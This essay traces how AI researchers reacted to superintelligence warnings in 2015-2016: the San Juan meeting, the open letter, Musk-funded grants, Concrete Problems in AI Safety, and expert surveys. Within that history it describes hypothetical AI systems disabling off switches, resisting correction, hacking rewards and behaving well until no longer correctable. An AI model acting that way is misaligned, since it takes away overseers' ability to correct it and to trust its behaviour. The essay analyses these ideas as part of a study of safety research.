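Russell reported that senior colleagues were "privately thinking" the field should take the issue very seriously, but he gave no names or numbers. Other evidence makes it plausible that people kept quiet. Davison admitted on his own website that writing about the singularity might hurt his standing in "the proper scientific circles". Khatchadourian found that it was difficult to take a middle position in public, partly because Bostrom's book had helped to polarise the debate. A speaker at a later conference on AI safety told of a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of the subject from his professor, and eventually learned that the professor was studying it secretly too.

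That story reached print through a conference participant, a blog post and a student's essay, so some details may have been embellished. Even if it is accurate, it shows that two people hid an interest, while Russell's claim was about concern among senior figures. He made a more modest claim to Khatchadourian, that "pretty much everyone" he talked to had seen progress they did not expect. He gave the example of a four-legged robot that regained its balance after one of its designers tried to kick it over. A researcher could be astonished by that robot without worrying about superintelligence.

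In the GiveWell conversation, Russell gave several reasons why his colleagues avoided the subject. For years it had been associated with science fiction and with a fringe of the field that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some experts saw any talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their work. Most were busy with more immediate problems, and nobody had a rigorous framework for studying the long-term ones. The last two reasons are close to Ng's, and a researcher could hold them without feeling defensive.

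Russell later became less patient. He told Ford that he had collected 25 to 30 arguments for ignoring the problem, and that none of them made sense. He suspected a "knee-jerk defensive reaction" from researchers who felt threatened by the thought. He was especially scornful of people in the field who now said AI would never succeed, after the field had spent sixty years proving philosophers wrong about that. His criticism was fair to anyone who said "never", but Ng, LeCun and Etzioni did not say it. Defensiveness may also explain why a researcher makes an argument, but it does not show what is wrong with the argument. Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively was reasonable in 2015, and Russell himself had named the lack of a technical framework as the key obstacle.

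### Shanahan, Selman and Horvitz

At the end of the GiveWell conversation, Russell suggested other people to talk to, including Murray Shanahan, Bart Selman and Eric Horvitz. So he thought all three were interested in the subject before the warnings, though he didn't say they shared his concern.

Shanahan's public role resembles Russell's. He thought the step from human-level to superintelligent AI could be very rapid, and the publisher of his book *The Technological Singularity* described superintelligence as both an existential threat and an existential opportunity. But there is no sign that Musk or Hawking converted him. The book was due out in August 2015, so he had probably begun it before they spoke.

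Progress in machine perception persuaded Selman that the question the Asilomar panel had treated as academic was real, and he helped write the open letter. He came to support safety research, but he still did not see an AI takeover as a big worry and should not be counted among the researchers who feared extinction.

Horvitz is harder to classify because his tone varied with the question. In a radio interview that Alexander quotes, he doubted that a virtual receptionist could lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. Asked whether the singularity was therefore ridiculous, he said that he had "mixed feelings" and that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth investing time and effort. Journalists cited him as a sceptic and Alexander cited him as an ally, both with support from his own words.

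### A student in Zurich

Matthew Rahtz, then a master's student at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, described his own change of mind in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (2017), published in the newsletter of a society for AI researchers. He had become interested in AI in about 2015 and was at first excited and "perhaps a little naive". He wrote that the worries of economists, philosophers and the mass media then "gradually seeped into" him and left him with a persistent unease. He thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made people take research on long-term risks seriously, but he did not name it, or anything else, as what had changed his mind.

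Rahtz had planned to argue that unemployment was the most urgent problem, but he changed his mind as he read further. A self-driving system that is right 99 per cent of the time is fairly easy to build, but a carmaker had said that the real requirement was 99.9999 per cent, which allows only one ten-thousandth as many errors. Rahtz concluded from this that automation would come gradually and with plenty of notice. He became more alarmed about autonomous weapons, having earlier let the hyperbole about killer robots put him off the subject.

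Like Ng, he thought that general AI was a long way off, but he wanted work on it to start early in case unsafe methods became too popular to replace. His research interests were the long-term risks of AI and safe reinforcement learning. He worried most that other researchers would come to see the subject as silly. He quoted Mustafa Suleyman, who had told a conference in 2015 that talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions was "absurd", and that the engineers in the room knew how hard it was to get any input into these systems. Suleyman had founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis, so even the founders of one company spoke about the danger very differently.

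Rahtz blamed the statements by Musk, Hawking and Gates for some of this defensiveness. He also listed the mass media among the influences that had made him uneasy, so the publicity may have helped bring him into a field whose reputation he thought it was damaging. One student's essay can't show how many others entered the field this way, or how many stayed away because the subject looked silly.

### The founders of OpenAI

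In a blog post of early 2015 on superhuman machine intelligence, Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. That December he, Musk and several AI researchers responded to the danger by founding a laboratory to build advanced AI, as Legg and his partners had done with DeepMind.

OpenAI's launch announcement was much milder than Altman's post. The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much good human-level AI could do, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could cause if built or used incorrectly. They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They set up OpenAI as a non-profit, encouraged its researchers to publish, and hoped AI would spread as widely and evenly as possible.

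This makes sense if human-level AI will arrive regardless of what any one group does, because who builds it then matters a great deal. Wide distribution also guards against a single company or government keeping the technology to itself. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom. A robot with a badly chosen goal has the same reason to disable its off switch no matter who owns it, and publishing the design would let more people build one. A new laboratory with a billion dollars behind it could also speed up the race that Russell had described to GiveWell.

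### Hinton at the Royal Society

Geoffrey Hinton was more pessimistic than many of the researchers on Alexander's list, but his pessimism did not change his work. In 2015 he gave the keynote address at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom also spoke. Bostrom told the audience that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full potential, then asked them to consider the danger of building it without thinking about ethics. A man in the audience objected that people could not even control basic computer worms. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated because some people thought the problem was probably hopeless, others thought it would solve itself, and both groups concluded that nobody had to make any effort now.

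Later that day Khatchadourian found Hinton and Bostrom talking in a crowd of researchers. Hinton did not expect AI to arrive before 2070. "I am in the camp that is hopeless," he said. Bostrom asked whether he meant AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Bostrom then asked why Hinton was doing the research.

Hinton replied that he had the usual arguments available, but that really "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

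The usual arguments presumably included the claim that somebody else would make the discovery if Hinton did not, but he chose not to excuse himself that way. His words recalled Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

Until then, Hinton had been describing a different fear from Bostrom's, about what governments would do with AI. Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents, which he said a baby can do because biology has wired its mother to respond. Otherwise, he said, less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

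Hinton was speaking at the end of a conference and might have chosen his words more carefully in print. But he had given Bostrom a date, a danger and a reason to doubt that people could stay in control. In a survey limited to those points, his answers would have been close to Russell's, though Russell was by then changing his research because of what he believed, while Hinton continued his existing work.

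## Turning the warning into a research programme

Hinton and LeCun both signed the open letter of January 2015, although Hinton doubted that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves and LeCun thought any such danger was remote. Both could sign because signing committed nobody to a view about extinction. The letter calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which the Future of Life Institute explained by saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

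Tom Dietterich, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, three of the approach's main supporters within the field, did not see superintelligence as an urgent danger. But a self-driving car that follows an instruction too literally has much the same fault as the superintelligence in Bostrom's book. Engineers could therefore work on the car's fault without first agreeing about superintelligence. Ng had complained that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, and this approach gave people like him a way to do so.

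### Three days in San Juan

The letter came out of a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute had planned the meeting for at least six months without telling the press, and Popular Science called it "genuinely secretive". The aim was to let people speak freely. Participants could not repeat what anyone had said without that person's permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The institute, Cambridge's CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided money and organisational help.

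Nine of the eleven members of the scientific committee worked in AI, including Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind, so outsiders had not imposed the meeting on the field. The programme began with milder subjects. After a morning of overviews, the first long session was about jobs and the second was about how and when anyone might create human-level AI. The organisers asked people in that session to hold questions about machines' goals and ethics until four o'clock. The participants reached "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" only then, on the Sunday afternoon, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. On both full days, Saturday and Sunday, people had more than two free hours after lunch, partly for discussions on the beach.

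Max Tegmark had expected trouble. "Someone advised me to put Valium in people's drinks," he told Khatchadourian, but by the time Bostrom spoke, people were ready to listen to each other. As the host, Tegmark had reason to think his meeting had gone well. Still, the participants agreed on a text within days. Nobody would have expected that from the Asilomar panel's sceptical report of 2009.

The caption to the group photograph names nearly eighty people, including Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Richard Sutton, Tomaso Poggio and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google and later co-founded OpenAI. It also lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, several economists and lawyers, and Google's general counsel. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Ng appear in neither the caption nor the published programme, so the first three probably endorsed the letter without taking part in the discussions behind it.

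### What the signatories endorsed

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that the letter already had more than seventy signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers when it appeared on 11 January. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni. Ng is not on that list or on the list of earliest signatories printed with the letter in AI Magazine. More than 11,000 people have signed, so he may have added his name later, but these lists don't show that he supported the letter.

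The letter mainly argues that AI researchers had mostly developed techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and that the field should now also study how to make the results good for society. It gives no date for human-level AI and does not call for a slowdown. For details and examples, it refers readers to the Future of Life Institute's research priorities paper, by Russell, Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey.

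The first half of the paper covers problems that already existed or soon would. Some are for economists, such as which jobs machines will take over first and whether a basic income would help. Others are for lawyers. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the paper points out, carmakers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. For computer scientists there are four topics:

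1. **Verification**: proving that a system meets its specification, or "Did I build the system right?"
2. **Validity**: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted, or "Did I build the right system?"
3. **Security**: stopping outsiders from tampering with it.
4. **Control**: letting people correct the system after it has started work.

Validity is the topic closest to Bostrom's worry, and the paper explains it with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. An engineer could prove that the robot meets its specification, and the floor would still be dirty. The specification should have required a clean floor instead of the collection of as much dirt as possible. According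 to the paper, programmers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

The second half of the paper applies the same four topics to systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system rewrites itself, because a formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that an equally powerful successor is reliable. Validity becomes harder too, since nobody could write down everything people care about, and even a literal rendering of a country's laws would leave out the common sense that judges bring to them. On security, Russell and his co-authors suggest building containers for systems that might misbehave. On control, they cite Omohundro and Bostrom on why a machine with a task would avoid being switched off, and propose research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction.

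The attachment therefore made Bostrom's argument about goals in the language of an engineering paper. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also asked for less than Bostrom did. They wrote that a "nonnegligible" probability that such systems will arrive is enough to justify a modest investment, as with insurance on a house. This is a better standard than the "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that Russell had proposed in 2014, because it at least excludes risks as remote as overpopulation on Mars.

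The paper's references include two surprising names, Ng and Etzioni. The paper cites Ng and Russell's 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what somebody does and works out what that person wants, as one possible way to give machines human values. Ng had therefore helped to invent one of the proposed methods, although he had done so for other reasons and said in 2015 that he saw no productive way to work on evil AI. Etzioni had written with Daniel Weld in 1994 that society would reject autonomous software "unless we have some credible means of making them safe", so he could sign the letter in 2015 without changing his mind.

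### Musk's ten million dollars

Four days after the letter appeared, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical work on AI, and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Musk gave the letter as his reason, saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," in a statement reprinted in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The letter does not contain the word "safety", so Musk may have read more into it than some signatories meant.

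About 300 teams applied for a total of nearly $100 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). On 1 July the Future of Life Institute announced grants totalling about $7 million to 37 of them. Musk provided $6 million of the budget for this round. Open Philanthropy, which then shared staff with GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the amount awarded at $6.5 million.

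The summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* show that "robust and beneficial" could cover a wide range of research. Stefano Ermon of Stanford wanted to give self-driving cars and other machines methods of probabilistic reasoning with guarantees, which would be useful whether or not anyone built a superintelligence. Peter Asaro proposed to study who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. By contrast, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned to work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, and Seth Baum planned to estimate how likely each step towards superintelligence was. Bostrom got the largest grant, $1.5 million, for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

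Several projects fell between these extremes. Dietterich wanted AI systems to cope with "unknown unknowns", things their designers had not anticipated. Such a system would first make sure that its actions avoided unsafe outcomes, and only then look for the best result. Owain Evans worked on how machines could learn what people want by watching them. Existing methods assumed that people always act in their own best interest, so a machine might watch a student put off an essay for a week and infer that the student did not want to write it. Evans proposed to include procrastination and impulsiveness in the machine's model of people. Both a shopping assistant and Russell's robot, which starts out unsure of its owner's values, would need this.

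Khatchadourian thought it significant that academics applied for Musk's money instead of mocking him. It was a change, but academics routinely apply for grants, and applying doesn't show that they feared superintelligence. Some of the research might also have gone ahead without these grants. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy considered it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere.

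Open Philanthropy also found that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, although it was the fastest-moving part of the field. One possible reason is that the grants were too small to attract well-paid deep learning researchers. After the first round, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the application was long and the likely grant small, and some at leading institutions did withdraw strong proposals.

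### Bugs, hackers and the sorcerer's apprentice

Dietterich and Horvitz, the second and third signatories of the letter, led the attempt to explain this position to other computer scientists. Two weeks after the letter, they published a first statement, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), on the blog of a computing research body. In October they followed it with *Rise of Concerns About AI* in the main magazine of the American computing society.

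They divided the near-term risks into five classes.

1. **Bugs.** Ordinary software errors have already caused deaths. Engineers test the software in autopilots and spacecraft with great care, but they have less idea how to guarantee the behaviour of a system that learned from data, especially in a situation it has never met. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested a second process that watches the first and raises an alarm when its behaviour departs from what the designer intended.
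2. **Cyberattacks.** An attacker need not break into a learning system to change its behaviour. Altering the data it learns from may be enough.
3. **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice".** People give a system an instruction that does not say what they mean, like the apprentice in the tale who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.
4. **Shared autonomy.** Control may pass from machine to human at a bad moment. Airliners have crashed after pilots took over from the autopilot without understanding what the aircraft was doing.
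5. **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation may be partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and the median wage.

Their example of the third risk is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport "as quickly as possible". If the car is designed only to minimise travel time, it might drive at 125 miles an hour. This would endanger pedestrians because the car's calculation leaves them out, not because of any malice.

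Dietterich and Horvitz saw the connection with Bostrom, writing that many stories about superintelligence out of control are "variations on this theme", in which people have failed to instruct a system correctly. They proposed that the system should work out what people intend, judge whether most people would find a plan reasonable, and recognise when to stop and "ask for directions". This is close to Loosemore's machine that has to ask before it acts. The proposal works only if the designers make the car take the passenger's objections into account when it chooses what to do.

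This problem is manageable with cars. The first car to race to the airport would frighten its passenger, and the maker would correct the program without any resistance from the car. Bostrom's machine would have a reason to resist correction, or to behave well until nobody could correct it. So the car example shows how a wrong goal leads to harm, but not why the harm might be permanent.

Dietterich and Horvitz were sceptical about superintelligence but did not dismiss the subject. Although they had objected to the idea on grounds of computational complexity and thought the danger slight and remote, they wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate" loss of control by any route. They said the field should develop safety practices if further study found a significant risk. But they urged colleagues to give most of their attention to the near-term challenges, and they asked industry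 and government for more money for these.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what Dietterich and Horvitz were doing. In a thread now called *misleading title removed*, the original poster thought they were emphasising the risks of less-than-human AI and playing down superintelligence. Another reader replied that the two men were near the top of the list of signatories and were telling the public not to panic about the Terminator, because researchers were taking safety seriously. Both readings are fair, since Dietterich and Horvitz wanted superintelligence studied but ranked it well below software bugs.

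### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The research priorities paper had listed dozens of topics, but few of them looked like projects that a deep learning researcher could start right away. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed some projects of that kind in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei had reviewed applications for Open Philanthropy in the grants round, and two of his co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had won grants in it.

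Amodei and his colleagues wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems. They thought that people could discuss these productively without bringing in superintelligence. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to care about vases (negative side effects).
- It might earn its reward without doing the work, like the vacuum cleaner that tips out its dirt (reward hacking).
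- Its owner cannot check every decision, such as whether a phone on the floor is rubbish (scalable oversight).
- It might learn by trying things, including putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It might learn its habits in an office and then go to work in a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The vase example shows how a philosopher's worry becomes a machine learning problem. Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room. The numbers in this example are invented.

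1. The robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 0.1 for every second it takes. The direct route takes 20 seconds and goes through the vase, for a score of 8. The way round takes 25 seconds and scores 7.5. The robot breaks the vase.
2. The designer adds a fine of 5 points for breaking the vase. The direct route now scores 3, and the robot goes round. But the room also contains a laptop, a lamp and a sleeping cat, and the designer cannot think of everything.
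3. The designer replaces this with a general fine of 1 point for anything, apart from the box, that ends up different from how it was at the start. Going through the vase breaks it and soaks the rug, so the direct route scores 6. The robot goes round, and nobody has had to mention vases.
4. While the robot is working, its owner puts a cup of tea on the table. The room has changed, which costs the robot a point. It can take the tea away in 5 seconds, which costs only half a point, so it does.
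5. The designer now compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The tea would have been there anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. The vase would have been whole, so breaking it still costs a point.

The last version is better, but it requires the robot to predict what would have happened without it, which is hard in a busy house. The designer also has to decide what counts as a change. Even so, each rule can be tested in a simulated room, unlike the arguments in *Superintelligence*. A researcher can count how often the robot breaks a vase or fails to bring the tea, and publish the results.

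In the fourth step, the robot interferes with its owner although nobody gave it that goal. Like the coffee robot that disables its off switch, it takes the tea because doing so raises its score. A reader who accepts the example accepts a small part of Bostrom's argument without having to imagine a machine more intelligent than people.

The paper's origins are some evidence of how the field received it. Researchers from Google's deep learning group, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it, so people at leading laboratories were now willing to put their names to work on AI safety. A later blog post, also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describes the paper as "a cornerstone of AI safety research" and credits it with influencing later studies and industry practice. That judgement dates from after safety had become an established subject, so it doesn't show what the average practitioner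 thought in the summer of 2016.

Researchers continued to draw up shared lists of research problems after that summer. Singapore hosted international meetings on them in April 2025 and May 2026, and the second produced the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The organisers wanted more public and private funding so that safety research would keep pace with AI systems' growing abilities. The 2015 letter contained a similar request, when the field was far smaller.

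### Whether the long term would drop out

Bostrom was not sure he liked this success. When Khatchadourian asked him about researchers' new interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he was dismayed and said he feared it would "swallow up" the longer-term concerns. But he then said it might be useful to build bridges to these researchers and make the long-term issue part of "a larger continuum".

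The 2015 grants did not bear out Bostrom's fear. His own centre received about a fifth of the money, and MIRI got a share. But he had reason to worry about what researchers would work on once the grants ran out. In 2015, work on self-driving cars produced results that companies would pay for and journal reviewers could check, while work on machines that hide their intentions produced neither. Owen Cotton-Barratt won one of the grants to study the trade-off between near-term and long-term work. He noted that people are better at solving problems close at hand, which draws them towards the near term. He also argued in favour of near-term work because it has to happen now or not at all, while more people can join the long-term work later. That argument holds only if there is some warning before the long-term problem arrives, and Bostrom thought there might not be.

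Some of the near-term research would help with the long-term problem more than the rest. Evans's work on learning from people who procrastinate could carry over to much more capable systems, which would also have to learn from imperfect people. Research on handing control back to a pilot would carry over less well, because an autopilot does not try to keep control.

Sceptics had the opposite complaint. They said campaigners were treating a signature on the letter as support for Bostrom, when it endorsed only good engineering. Selman, who had helped write the letter, gave them some grounds. He told Popular Science about problems with systems that achieve a goal in a way nobody expected. The magazine's example was a mortgage lender's software that breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Selman thought "a few people" might study superintelligence to find out whether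 it was possible, as theoretical physicists study a cosmic cataclysm.

Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how many signatories had meant to support research on loss of control, but argued that this hardly mattered. If they had meant to, their opinion was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had not, people well placed to examine the issue had signed without examining it, which was also a reason for others to worry and prepare. The second half of this argument is weak, because a busy professor who signs a four-paragraph letter without studying the attachment may have thought about superintelligence for years and rejected it, as Etzioni had. The argument also counts both agreement and indifference as grounds for concern, so researchers could express doubt only by refusing to sign.

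The letter went somewhat beyond ordinary engineering. Its signatories stated that the attached paper gave examples of research that could help society, and those examples include research on machines that resist being switched off. Anyone who signed after reading the paper had agreed that such research was worth doing, though not necessarily by them. Musk read more into the letter than that, but it still went further than most of the Asilomar panel had wanted to go in public in 2009.

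## What the surveys found

The signatures on the 2015 letter show who supported safety research, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Surveys can measure such beliefs. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, before the warnings. In the spring of 2016, Oren Etzioni ran another, as did a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. None of the surveys was run by a neutral party. Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, Etzioni became one of the book's best-known critics, and Grace's team thanked Bostrom for inspiring its work and had support from his institute and the Future of Life Institute.

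### Four groups and one average

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume HLMI would exist one day and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They sent the questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 replies.

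| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All four | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

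The abstract of their paper uses the bottom row, adding the 18 per cent to another 13 per cent for "on balance bad", and reports that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. That average mostly reflects whom Müller and Bostrom wrote to and who answered. As *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes, the AGI participants supplied over 40 per cent of the replies, though they were a small minority of the field. Together with the Thessaloniki participants, most of whom did no technical work, they supplied two-thirds of the replies. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the Oxford ones, so these respondents knew who was surveying them.

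The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 14 per cent if each group counts equally, but about 7 per cent if only the Greek association and the most-cited authors count.

The 8 per cent from the most-cited authors is the best available figure for how established AI researchers saw the danger before the warnings, but it is unreliable. It is the mean of only 29 answers, so a few very worried people could have raised it considerably. If 25 of them had answered 2 per cent and four had answered 45, the mean would still have been about 8. The invitation also said that the results would go into a book with "Dangers" in its subtitle, which may have discouraged people who found the subject silly from answering.

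Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had been criticising AI for decades and had given a keynote talk in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether others who had not replied agreed with him, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them and pressed them by email. Three responded. The two most-cited authors among the three expected HLMI earlier than their group's average, the opposite of what Dreyfus's letter would suggest. But three people are too few to settle the question, and the check compared only their dates, not their estimates of the risk.

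### The conference authors and Russell's argument

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) avoided several of these problems. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The invitation did not mention the subject, the survey took about 12 minutes, and the team paid people who finished it. Of the researchers contacted, 352 (21 per cent) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. In this survey, HLMI meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's.

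Grace's team also asked respondents to judge an argument, which the other two surveys did not do. The argument was Stuart Russell's passage on imperfect objectives and instrumental goals, taken from the Edge discussion. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that it put Bostrom and Yudkowsky's standard argument in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". Respondents said whether the passage described an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI.

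| Is it an important problem? | | How valuable is work on it today? | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable as other problems | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Of the respondents, 70 per cent thought the problem at least moderately important, and 63 per cent thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the results as broad support for the "premises and conclusions" of AI safety arguments. The first figure shows support for the premises. But Bostrom and Russell also concluded that researchers should start work soon, and most respondents ranked that work below work on other problems.

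The respondents were less persuaded by the argument for an intelligence explosion. Only 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI. The questions used different scales, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with those on Russell's argument. Still, they fit the public debate, in which the critics' technical objections were stronger against a sudden explosion than against the argument about goals.

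### Important, but not now

Of every 100 respondents in the table, 30 said that the problem was unimportant or not real, and 63 said that work on it was less valuable than other work. Few people would recommend work on a problem they consider unimportant, so the 30 can be assumed to be among the 63. If they are, another 33 respondents thought the problem important but other work more valuable, and the remaining 37 thought the problem important and work on it at least as valuable as other work.

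Roughly a third of respondents therefore rejected the problem, a third accepted it but would have worked on something else, and a third accepted it and thought it worth working on now. If some of those who rejected the problem still valued work on it, the middle group was larger than 33 percent. The median answers, "moderately important" and "less valuable", both belong to that group.

A researcher can consistently think that a problem is important and that work on it is less valuable than other work. Suppose she thinks controlling advanced AI is three times as important as better speech recognition, but expects a year's work on it to achieve only a fifth as much. She would then value that year three-fifths as much as a year on speech recognition. Ng raised this kind of doubt when he questioned whether work on controlling advanced AI could be productive.

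Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, but their other answers suggest some. Difficulty was probably not the main one, since 42 per cent thought the problem about as hard as others in AI, 33 per cent thought it harder and 26 per cent thought it easier. Timing is a more likely reason. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 45 years. Asked what people misunderstood about AI risk, 74 respondents gave an example. The most common, named by 13 of them, was that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Only six mentioned the idea that AI would be human-like or sentient. Eleven listed the belief that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, so some respondents regarded the danger itself as a misunderstanding.

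Alexander suspected that the respondents were not following through on their beliefs. He compared them to people who agree that the poor need food more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries. He estimated that half the researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within ten years, about 40 per cent thought the intelligence explosion argument more likely right than wrong, and 70 per cent accepted Russell's point. He multiplied these figures to estimate that 14 per cent believed all three, yet only 5 per cent had called the problem one of the most important in the field.

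His multiplication treats the three beliefs as independent, which he admitted he could not check. He also counts anyone who gives HLMI only a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. That chance is a reason to want somebody working on the problem, but not necessarily a reason to make it the top priority. Alexander also disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for the survey somewhat.

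The 63 per cent is also hard to interpret because the survey had no comparison topic. Researchers generally choose problems they think are worth solving, so most will rate somebody else's specialty below their own. If Grace's team had asked the same question about machine translation or robot grasping, a majority might have called those less valuable too. For a topic few of the respondents worked on, 36 per cent is therefore a fairly high share to rate it at least as valuable as the rest of the field.

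Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 48 per cent of respondents wanted more than there was, while 12 per cent wanted less. The 48 per cent is hard to compare with the 8 per cent who rated work on Russell's problem above other work, because the survey defined safety research broadly. Its examples included making machine learning easier for people to interpret, formal verification and policy research, as well as long-term existential risk. An engineer who wanted fewer bugs in self-driving cars could have answered "more" without being concerned about superintelligence. The question was also about a change from the 2016 level, which was low, so a respondent could want twice as many people working on safety and still think that the average researcher should do something else.

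### One chance in twenty

The most quoted number from the 2016 survey is the median probability of 5 per cent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. Half the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a mean of 9 per cent from the same 2016 data. On average, respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, giving 57 per cent to the two good outcomes and 23 per cent to the two bad ones.

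All these figures assume that HLMI will eventually exist, so respondents who doubted that may have thought the overall risk lower. The form may also have raised the number. Its five boxes had to add up to 100, and somebody who had never considered extinction could easily have put 5 in the last box because 0 looked overconfident. Grace acknowledged on the AI Impacts page that the result might come from people misusing small probabilities. She still thought it notable whenever scientists give their own project a one in twenty chance of ending that badly, and she was right, because even a true median of 1 per cent would be a remarkable thing for a profession to believe about its work.

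The wording of the questions certainly affected other answers. Respondents who were asked about the automation of all tasks gave it an even chance of happening within 45 years, while those asked about all occupations gave it an even chance within 122 years. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so the second estimate should have been no later than the first. Since the estimates differed by 77 years depending on the wording, the researchers probably did not have settled opinions about extinction either.

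### How many people answered, and who they were

Each of the 352 people received a random subset of the survey, so not all of them saw the questions about Russell's argument. AI Impacts reports that 118 people answered the question about misunderstandings, and that between 59 and 71 answered each question about what drives progress in AI. It gives no count for Russell's argument, the 5 per cent figure or the priority of safety research.

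The published percentages can be used to estimate the minimum number of people who answered the question about the value of the work. "Much more valuable" was chosen by 1.4 per cent. That could be one person out of 69 to 74, but no total in that range also produces the other four percentages in the column. Two people out of 138 would fit all five. So if Grace's team rounded correctly, at least 138 people answered, and possibly many more. With 138 answers, the 63 per cent could be off by about eight points in either direction by chance, which would still leave a majority.

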